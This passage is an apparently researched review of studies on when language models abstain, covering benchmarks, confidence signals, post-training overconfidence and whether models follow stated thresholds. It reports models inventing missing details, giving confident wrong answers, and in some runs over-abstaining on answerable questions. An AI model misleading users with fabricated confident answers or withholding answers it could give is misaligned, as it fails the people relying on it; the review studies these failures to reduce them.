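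A reply counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification, corrects the premise or answers only in part. This is broader than saying "I don't know", but a correction or a request for details is more useful on most of these questions. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 0.71, and GPT-4o averaged 0.69. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. These models are from 2024, so little can be inferred from their absolute scores about the leading models of autumn 2026.

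### Did reasoning training reduce abstention?

In their most cited result, Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through intermediate steps before answering, reduced abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, each with the ordinary model it was fine-tuned from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
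|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, which average 24, so "24%" evidently means percentage points. Relative to the models' starting recall, the drop was about 35%. The reasoning models often invented the missing details, and some expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer.

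Comparing each reasoning model with the model it was trained from rules out differences in size or original training text as causes of the gap. But there were only two pairs, and neither reasoning model was among the strongest of its time. The researchers also cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and then prompted for a final answer. For s1.1, they added the words "Final Answer:", which may have encouraged a definite reply.

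Their other evidence is mixed. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy but left abstention flat on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it on another. On science questions, OpenAI's o1 abstained most at medium effort (0.78, against 0.63 at low effort and 0.60 at high). The team suspects that rewarding correct final answers biases models towards confident replies. They could check this directly in Tülu 3, a series of models released after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, lowered average recall by only 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger.

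Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench* is an independent implementation of the test, but its published run covers only Llama 3.1 8B, so it does not settle the matter. On a sample of 2,104 questions, the model's overall recall was 0.657, close to the original 0.66, but its recall on the altered MMLU mathematics problems was 0.51, compared with 0.65 originally. Precision was 0.54, so almost half of the replies graded as abstentions were to answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 1 for most models on most datasets and focused on recall, but the lower precision in this run suggests that over-abstention may be a bigger problem than that focus implies.

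The AA-Omniscience results are evidence against the general claim that reasoning makes models unable to abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon both abstain often at a high reasoning setting. But the test's questions all have answers, and its instructions encourage abstention, so the results can't show whether these models would detect a missing detail or a false premise.

### Giving the model an option to abstain

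A test's instructions have a large effect on how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more, without a significant loss of precision.

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2025) compares several forms of instruction on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice dataset. The dataset combines answerable and unanswerable questions, common and rare subjects, and factual and reasoning tasks. Models are scored with a table that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so a model can't do well by abstaining on everything. The evaluation requires only the models' replies, not token probabilities, so it can be used on closed commercial systems.

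Even GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B had difficulty abstaining. Strict instructions helped, and so did chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. This is compatible with the AbstentionBench result, because reasoning fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting doesn't. The problem may therefore be more what the training rewards than reasoning before answering.

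*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested open and closed models on medical multiple-choice questions. It measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers built to include the right one a chosen percentage of the time. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. Highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain.

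Adding an explicit option to abstain consistently increased the models' measured uncertainty and led to safer abstention. It had a far greater effect than rewording the questions to make them harder, while larger models and advanced prompting brought little improvement. The result is less informative about ordinary conversation, because a patient typing a question into a chatbot doesn't supply such an option, whereas an exam or clinical form can easily include one.

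### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A model asked when Charlotte Brontë published *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* might reply "1848" with high confidence. The novel did appear that year, but Anne Brontë wrote it. When a question contains a false premise like this, the model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether it should abstain.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examines whether one signal can detect both problems. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Four of them received 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, and the fifth received 120 of each. Wagner sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that were unanswerable.

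For each model he trained simple classifiers on two kinds of information. One was answer confidence, taken from token probabilities. The other was the hidden state (the numbers a model computes internally), recorded at the end of the question, before the model begins to reply. He repeated the comparison on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on false premises. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

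| Information used | SelfAware: right or wrong answer | SelfAware: answerable or not | CREPE: sound or false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone | not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Answer confidence is moderately good at predicting errors but poor at detecting unanswerable questions. Gemma's average confidence, in standardized units, was 0.77 on questions it got right, −0.23 on those it got wrong and −0.05 on unanswerable ones. Low confidence could therefore indicate either a wrong answer or an unanswerable question. The hidden-state classifier for answerability detected unanswerable questions well, but its scores barely differed between right and wrong answers. Its averages were 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions.

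The hidden state's near-perfect scores on SelfAware are misleading. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions come from different sources and often sound philosophical. CREPE is a fairer test, since both kinds of question come from the same forum. The hidden state's advantage was smaller there, and answer confidence was close to useless. Asking the models whether a premise was sound gave an AUROC of 0.67 at best. When Wagner told a model to check premises before answering, it also disputed sound ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving that instruction only when the hidden-state classifier suspected a problem tripled the precision of the model's challenges.

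A single confidence cutoff withholds many wrong answers and many answers to unanswerable questions, but it also withholds many correct answers. Wagner set limits of 15% on answers to unanswerable questions and 50% on wrong answers, then looked for a policy that met both. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single confidence cutoff kept 31% of the correct answers, while separate cutoffs for confidence and answerability kept 75%. A learned combination of the two signals kept 81%, but it couldn't show how much of the remaining risk came from unanswerable questions and how much from wrong answers. A single score can therefore work if it reflects answerability as well as confidence.

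All five models are small by the standards of 2026, and a limit of 50% on wrong answers is generous. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable SelfAware questions right, so the estimates for correct answers are based on few cases.

### Sources of error in the tests

Because AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers, incorrect answer keys on 3% of the questions could lower a model's score by 6 points. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard enough. This kind of filtering tends to keep questions with incorrect keys, because good models appear to fail them. But only about 5% of Gemini 4 Carbon's replies in the new version count as wrong, so incorrect keys can't be common among the questions it attempted.

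Models may also have seen test questions in training. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets of questions differed by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that publication had not inflated the results by October 2026. AbstentionBench has no private questions to compare. Kirichenko and colleagues point out one clear overlap. The developers of Tülu 3 trained it on part of a dataset that the benchmark also draws from.

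Giving models search would change what both kinds of test measure. AA-Omniscience tests only what a model can recall without looking anything up, and a chatbot that can look up a court case may have no reason to abstain. Some AbstentionBench questions would become answerable, because a model with search can find out who holds the marathon record today.

The graders make mistakes too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its overall index in August, scores rose slightly, though the rankings stayed largely the same. AbstentionBench's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample and missed 17% of the abstentions they identified. Its instructions also include the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which could bias its grading.

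If the judge made such errors equally often for every model, they would narrow the gap between reasoning and ordinary models, so they couldn't explain the 24-point drop. The drop would be suspect only if the judge were worse at recognising abstention in reasoning models' replies. The human annotators checked replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so their sample can't rule this out.

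## Confidence signals and whether they drive abstention

Test scores show how often models abstain, but not why. A common explanation is that a model has some internal estimate of how likely it is to be right and abstains when that estimate is low. The claim that language models have such an estimate largely began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic. It found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and could often judge whether their own answers were true. Researchers now measure confidence in at least six ways.

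| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement among samples | Replies only | Several more answers, plus comparing their meanings |
| Confidence stated in words | Replies only | One short reply |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short step, or more if the model first sees alternative answers |
| P(IK) | Token probabilities or a trained predictor | One short step, before any answer |
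| Hidden-state classifier | The model's internals and labelled examples | Almost none once trained |

### How each signal is computed

Answer-token probability is the simplest. If the answer is a single token, such as the number of a multiple-choice option, its probability serves as the confidence. For longer answers, researchers often use the geometric mean, so that an answer doesn't score lower just for being long:

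confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The geometric mean of two token probabilities, 0.9 and 0.4, gives a confidence of 0.6. This score mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, because an answer's probability is split among the different ways to phrase it.

Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem. Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

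| Meaning | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | "Anne Brontë" (3), "It was Anne Brontë" (2), "Anne, the youngest of the sisters" (1) | 0.6 |
| Charlotte | "Charlotte Brontë" (2), "It was Charlotte Brontë" (1) | 0.3 |
| Emily | "Emily Brontë" (1) | 0.1 |

The confidence is the share of the largest group, 0.6, although no single wording has a share above 0.3. If this confidence is calibrated, the model should answer when the error penalty is 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, and abstain when the penalty is 3, which sets it at 75%. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15.

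Semantic entropy uses the same groups but takes all their shares into account:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten replies agree and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Without grouping replies by meaning, the six different wordings would give 1.70, and the model would look much less sure than it is.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, while entropy without grouping, P(True) and a hidden-state classifier all scored between 0.69 and 0.70. A version based only on counts, like the example above, did about as well as the full method. But grouping can fail. When some replies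 gave the full date of a television launch and others only the year, the method treated them as different answers and the model as unsure. Semantic entropy is also meant for arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

Asking a model to state its confidence works even with closed commercial systems. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed four models their own answers and had them choose among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probability in three of the four models. Across all four, its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for token probability. But stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to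 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. (The paper gives higher AUROCs for token probability, 0.81 to 0.90, where it describes the calibration step.) For abstention, weak discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration, because relabelling the confidence levels can't correct it.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its proposed answer being true. The model is shown the question and the answer, and the score is the probability of the token "True" in its reply. Kadavath and colleagues got better results when they first showed the model several of its own sampled answers. A weakness of P(True) is that the model judges its own work. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

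P(IK), short for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it proposes an answer, of the probability that it knows the answer, so a system can use it to decide whether to search first. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), and the predictions rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source material. They generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it can answer. In Wagner's tests, this separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.88, depending on the model, but the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.66 on the false premises in CREPE.

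A hidden-state classifier, like the ones Wagner trained, adds almost no computation per question, but its accuracy depends on its training examples. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. These classifiers can also miss errors that follow a strong learned association. The hidden state contains other signals, such as whether a name is familiar, that are easy to mistake for knowledge of the answer.

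### Does confidence make models abstain?

A signal can predict errors without affecting what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tested whether confidence drives abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

The researchers made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility. For the winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". They used another 1,000 questions to calibrate the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was extremely overconfident.

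In phase 1 the models had to pick one of the four answers, so the researchers could measure confidence before abstaining was possible. Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Abstained | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% | 1.5 |
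| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% | 1.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% | 1.4 |

Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention in phase 2 for all four models. For GPT-4o, a 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But a model of GPT-4o's abstentions based on confidence alone had a pseudo-*R*² of only 0.11 (0 means no improvement over ignoring confidence), so much of the variation remained unexplained.

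The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, gives the error penalty above which the option to abstain improved a model's score. For three of the four models, this penalty is well above 1. GPT-4o gave up 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, so at a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by answering every question. The prompt encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and by telling the models it was "better to be safe than sorry".

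To test causation, the researchers changed Gemma's hidden state directly in phase 3. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave them a "confidence" direction, which they added to or subtracted from the hidden state while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of these questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% with no push. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The intervention therefore controlled how often Gemma abstained but did little to improve its choice of which questions to answer.

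Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence. The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks because Gemma always chose its most probable option, so moving probability from "abstain" to an answer is almost the same as deciding to answer. The experiment shows convincingly that this internal direction controls abstention. The evidence that the direction represents confidence in being right is less convincing, though the predictions from phase 1 support that interpretation.

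In phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Gemma hardly reacted to the original wording, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold and its phase 1 confidence had about equal effects on abstention. None of the models followed the threshold exactly. A model with 80% confidence should answer until the threshold passes 80%, but GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The figure was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

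### Correctness adds nothing once confidence is known

A model's hidden state might also contain information about whether its answer is correct that its confidence doesn't reflect. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Gemma's answer would be correct from its hidden state just before it answered. They then removed the part of the classifier's prediction that token probability and stated confidence explained. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance. On this evidence, Gemma does not abstain more often on wrong answers than its confidence would predict.

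The classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the test can't rule out knowledge that a simple classifier fails to detect.

Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it predicted errors less well than token probability did. After they accounted for both measures, Gemma's hidden state still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, and the researchers don't know what this extra signal is. All these results come from models that gave a one-token answer without reasoning first, so they may not hold for models that reason before answering.

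If a system uses confidence to decide when to abstain, its decisions can only be as good as its confidence estimates. A system that answers whenever its confidence exceeds *t* will give every wrong answer whose confidence is above *t*. Raising *t* enough to block such an answer also blocks every right answer with lower confidence. If all ten samples in the earlier example had named Charlotte Brontë, the confidence would be 1 and the semantic entropy 0, and the wrong answer would pass any threshold below 1. The same is true when a developer applies the threshold outside the model.

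### What post-training does to confidence

A "base" model has been pretrained but has not yet had the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why base models tend to be calibrated even at the level of meaning. Suppose a base model gives some answers 70% confidence, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering the probability of those answers would improve the model's predictions of text, so pretraining should already have made this adjustment if it was easy to learn. To make it, the model must be able to tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for a short answer but much harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

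They proved part of this argument and tested its predictions on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models giving one-word or one-sentence answers were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned before answering were not.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with a token probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, partly because the post-trained models gave far more answers, right or wrong, at that confidence level. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the results a user would get by accepting only answers at or above 0.95.

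| Model | Coverage, base → post-trained | Selective risk, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% → 25% | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% → 31% | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% → 25% | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% → 24% | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% → 40% | 4% → 23% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. All five base models meet that standard and none of the post-trained ones do.

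Counts from Huang and colleagues suggest that the chat format contributes at least as much as changes to the weights to the rise in confident errors after post-training, although the team attributes most of the rise to the weights. Post-trained Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with the format and 864 without it, while the base model made 63, so removing the format eliminated about half of the rise. The share was about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. The weights also matter, since even without the format all three models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base versions.

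Sampling again often doesn't expose these errors. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors were stable, with the same false name coming back. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, because their models were also post-trained. The difference may come from how the questions were selected. If the 0.51 comes mainly from questions on which the model was already very confident, it would understate how well the method works on ordinary questions.

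Several parts of post-training could cause overconfidence. Some methods train a model against a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues showing that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. Rewarding only correct final answers can also lead to overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics made Qwen3-8B more accurate, but its calibration error on a set of competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

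The effect on abstention itself is less uniform. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model standard training in mathematics, and its average score rose from 46.6% to 67.2%. On AbstentionBench, its recall fell from 59.5% to 49.9% when the prompt explicitly invited abstention, but rose from 38.7% to 45.2% when the prompt did not. The training seems to have weakened the model's response to the invitation rather than its general tendency to abstain.

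Developers can change the training to limit the damage. Li and colleagues first taught the model to compare two pieces of reasoning and judge which was more trustworthy. Compared with standard training, this raised its mathematics score by 2.2 points and its abstention F1, which combines precision and recall, by 5.6 points. Huang and colleagues capped how far training could raise a preferred reply's score above a rejected one's, which cut confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35%.

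Another approach rewards accurate confidence directly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. Training everything at once failed because the reward for the earlier estimate was too weak and the estimates collapsed to a handful of values, so the researchers split the training into two stages. But in the comparisons in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, existing ways of improving calibration during reinforcement learning reduced accuracy.

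## Making abstention follow a chosen threshold

Confidence estimates help a user only if they are compared with the level of certainty the user wants. The simplest way to do this is to put the threshold in the prompt: "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure." Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, says that to comply, a model must be able to abstain, apply the threshold to a probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model is able to abstain.

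### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), each saved at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. Half of the 1,000 short-answer questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The prompts used the open-rubric wording of Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0.

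On 500 of the questions, Moon also added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Each cell below gives the abstention rate, in percent, without that line and then with it. The first four rows are the final versions of the main models, and the last two are larger models that Moon tested in a side experiment.

| Model | No threshold | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
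| OLMo 3 7B | 12 → 58 | 80 → 97 | 70 → 97 | 68 → 98 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2 → 23 | 8 → 82 | 4 → 76 | 3 → 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 → 81 | 5 → 95 | 6 → 94 | 5 → 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 → 48 | 12 → 92 | 10 → 93 | 8 → 94 |
| Mean of all 12 checkpoints | 4 → 54 | 24 → 93 | 20 → 91 | 19 → 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 → 42 | 19 → 63 | 17 → 66 | 19 → 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 → 18 | 17 → 38 | 16 → 40 | 14 → 41 |

At *t* = 0.75, the added line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change in *t* lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should raise abstention.

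Abstention was already at 93% with the line and *t* = 0.5, so it couldn't rise much further. But abstention in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have risen much more, and it rose by only about 3 points. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the value of *t* did. At *t* = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced 35% and 10% abstention. A request to say "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%.

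Moon also checked the decisions on individual questions. If a model's probability of being right doesn't depend on the threshold, a model that declines a question at 50% should also decline it at 90%. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one broke it on 40%. Random variation or a change in the model's estimate could explain some of these reversals. They also depend on what counts as an abstention. When Moon counted only replies that openly declined in their first sentence, almost all the reversals were in OLMo 3.

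With the added line there were few reversals, so the abstention rate could in principle be flat because the model follows the threshold but gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. The final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions at *t* = 0.5, and when forced to answer those it got 32% right, so it would have been correct to decline most of them. But a well-calibrated model would have identified many of the answers it was likely to get right. P(True), the model's own rating of a proposed answer, contained enough information to do this once Moon had recalibrated it.

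### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. To test this, Moon gave the models that estimate. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that follows the threshold gives the answer when *t* is 0.5 and abstains when *t* is 0.9.

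Responsiveness is the drop in the probability of answering when *t* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for stated probabilities between those two values, minus the same drop for stated probabilities outside them. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model that ignores *t* scores 0. A model with its thresholds in the right place can score as low as 0.22 if it responds gradually instead of switching sharply at *t*. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, far below that.

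When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models can therefore make some use of the rule when given only numbers, but not when the prompt also contains a question and answer. One reason may be that Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) for the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present, yet their abstention on ordinary questions hardly changed with *t*, so being able to use a supplied probability isn't enough to make abstention follow the threshold.

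Moon's test of the remaining requirement, a usable estimate, was inconclusive. He compared the questions each model declined with an equal number whose answers had the lowest P(True). The models withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by using P(True), but the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints and changed with the grading method.

Without the added line, more than a third of the abstentions were implicit, meaning the model never stated that it was abstaining and a grader had to infer it from the reply. Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model wrote them or how the graders marked them, and a separate Claude model also labelled them. The main grader, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for simple text matching. On 60 replies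 chosen because those two methods disagreed, the Qwen3 grader was right on 86.7% and text matching on 10.0%. The random sample contained no replies to prompts with the added line, but "I abstain" is much easier to grade than an implicit abstention.

Moon, the study's only author, says he fixed his main hypotheses in advance, but an outside timestamp confirms only that the plan existed before grading, when he already had the probe's outputs. The four main models also share parts of their training recipes, so they are not 12 independent cases. These limitations cast little doubt on a rise from 20% to 91%, but it is much less clear that the result applies to frontier models, since Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters. One of those, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above a system that never answers at *t* = 0.75, whereas all 12 smaller checkpoints scored below that system.

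### Why other studies found more or less response

According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as *t* rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a system that never answers. The models in the study by Kumaran and colleagues also abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of that study's questions at a threshold of only 10%. Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the threshold would have answered every question.

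Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty for a wrong answer. Their test, RiskEval, uses penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, which correspond to confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. They tested models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on graduate-level science questions, school mathematics problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models' stated confidence also barely changed with the penalty, and telling them to use it to decide whether to answer made a negligible difference. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, only 12% of the decisions by DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode matched what its stated confidence implied.

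Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *I-CALM* with a prompt that asks for a confidence figure, announces payoffs and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

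On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions without special instructions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its right ones. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of questions, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones 28.7% better than a stated-confidence cutoff that answered the same share of questions, though GPT-5 mini did slightly better with the cutoff.

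A model can be good at choosing which questions to answer without following the payoffs. I-CALM's payoffs imply a threshold of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 70%, but only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. Its average payoff works out to 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by never answering. With the plain "I don't know" instruction, it would have scored 0.45 under the same payoffs.

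GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to penalties in RiskEval but abstained often under I-CALM, so model size can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different questions, and only I-CALM awards points for abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that this award had the largest effect of any part of their prompt. Moon's prompts also awarded points for abstaining, but the number of points made almost no difference. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns points but barely to how many, which would explain both results.

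The task format probably also matters. On their multiple-choice questions, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and only then apply the threshold. Moon cites earlier experiments by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the prompt split the decision into similar steps. When an open-ended question comes with a one-sentence rule, the model has to do these steps implicitly.

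### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model won't apply the threshold, a developer can apply it in ordinary software. Wang and colleagues tested the simplest version on Humanity's Last Exam, releasing an answer only when the model's stated confidence exceeded the threshold. This improved the scores of all ten models they list. With scores adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But every model still scored less than the zero that a system would get by never answering. The models' stated confidence was too high, with Gemini 3 Flash's averaging 89% and having a calibration error of 0.50.

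Recalibration can correct this kind of error. It takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer all of them.
2. Record a confidence score for each answer, such as P(True), and whether the answer is right.
3. Fit a curve that converts each score into the share of answers with that score that were right. If answers scored around 0.95 are right 60% of the time, the curve turns 0.95 into 0.60.
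4. For each new question, get an answer and its score, convert the score, and release the answer only if the result exceeds *t*.

Raising *t* then cannot increase the number of answers released. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line across Moon's 12 checkpoints. The gain is the average score minus *t*, which is the score for never answering.

| Threshold | Coverage, line / external | Answers right, line / external | Gain, line / external | Gain with perfect selection |
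|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

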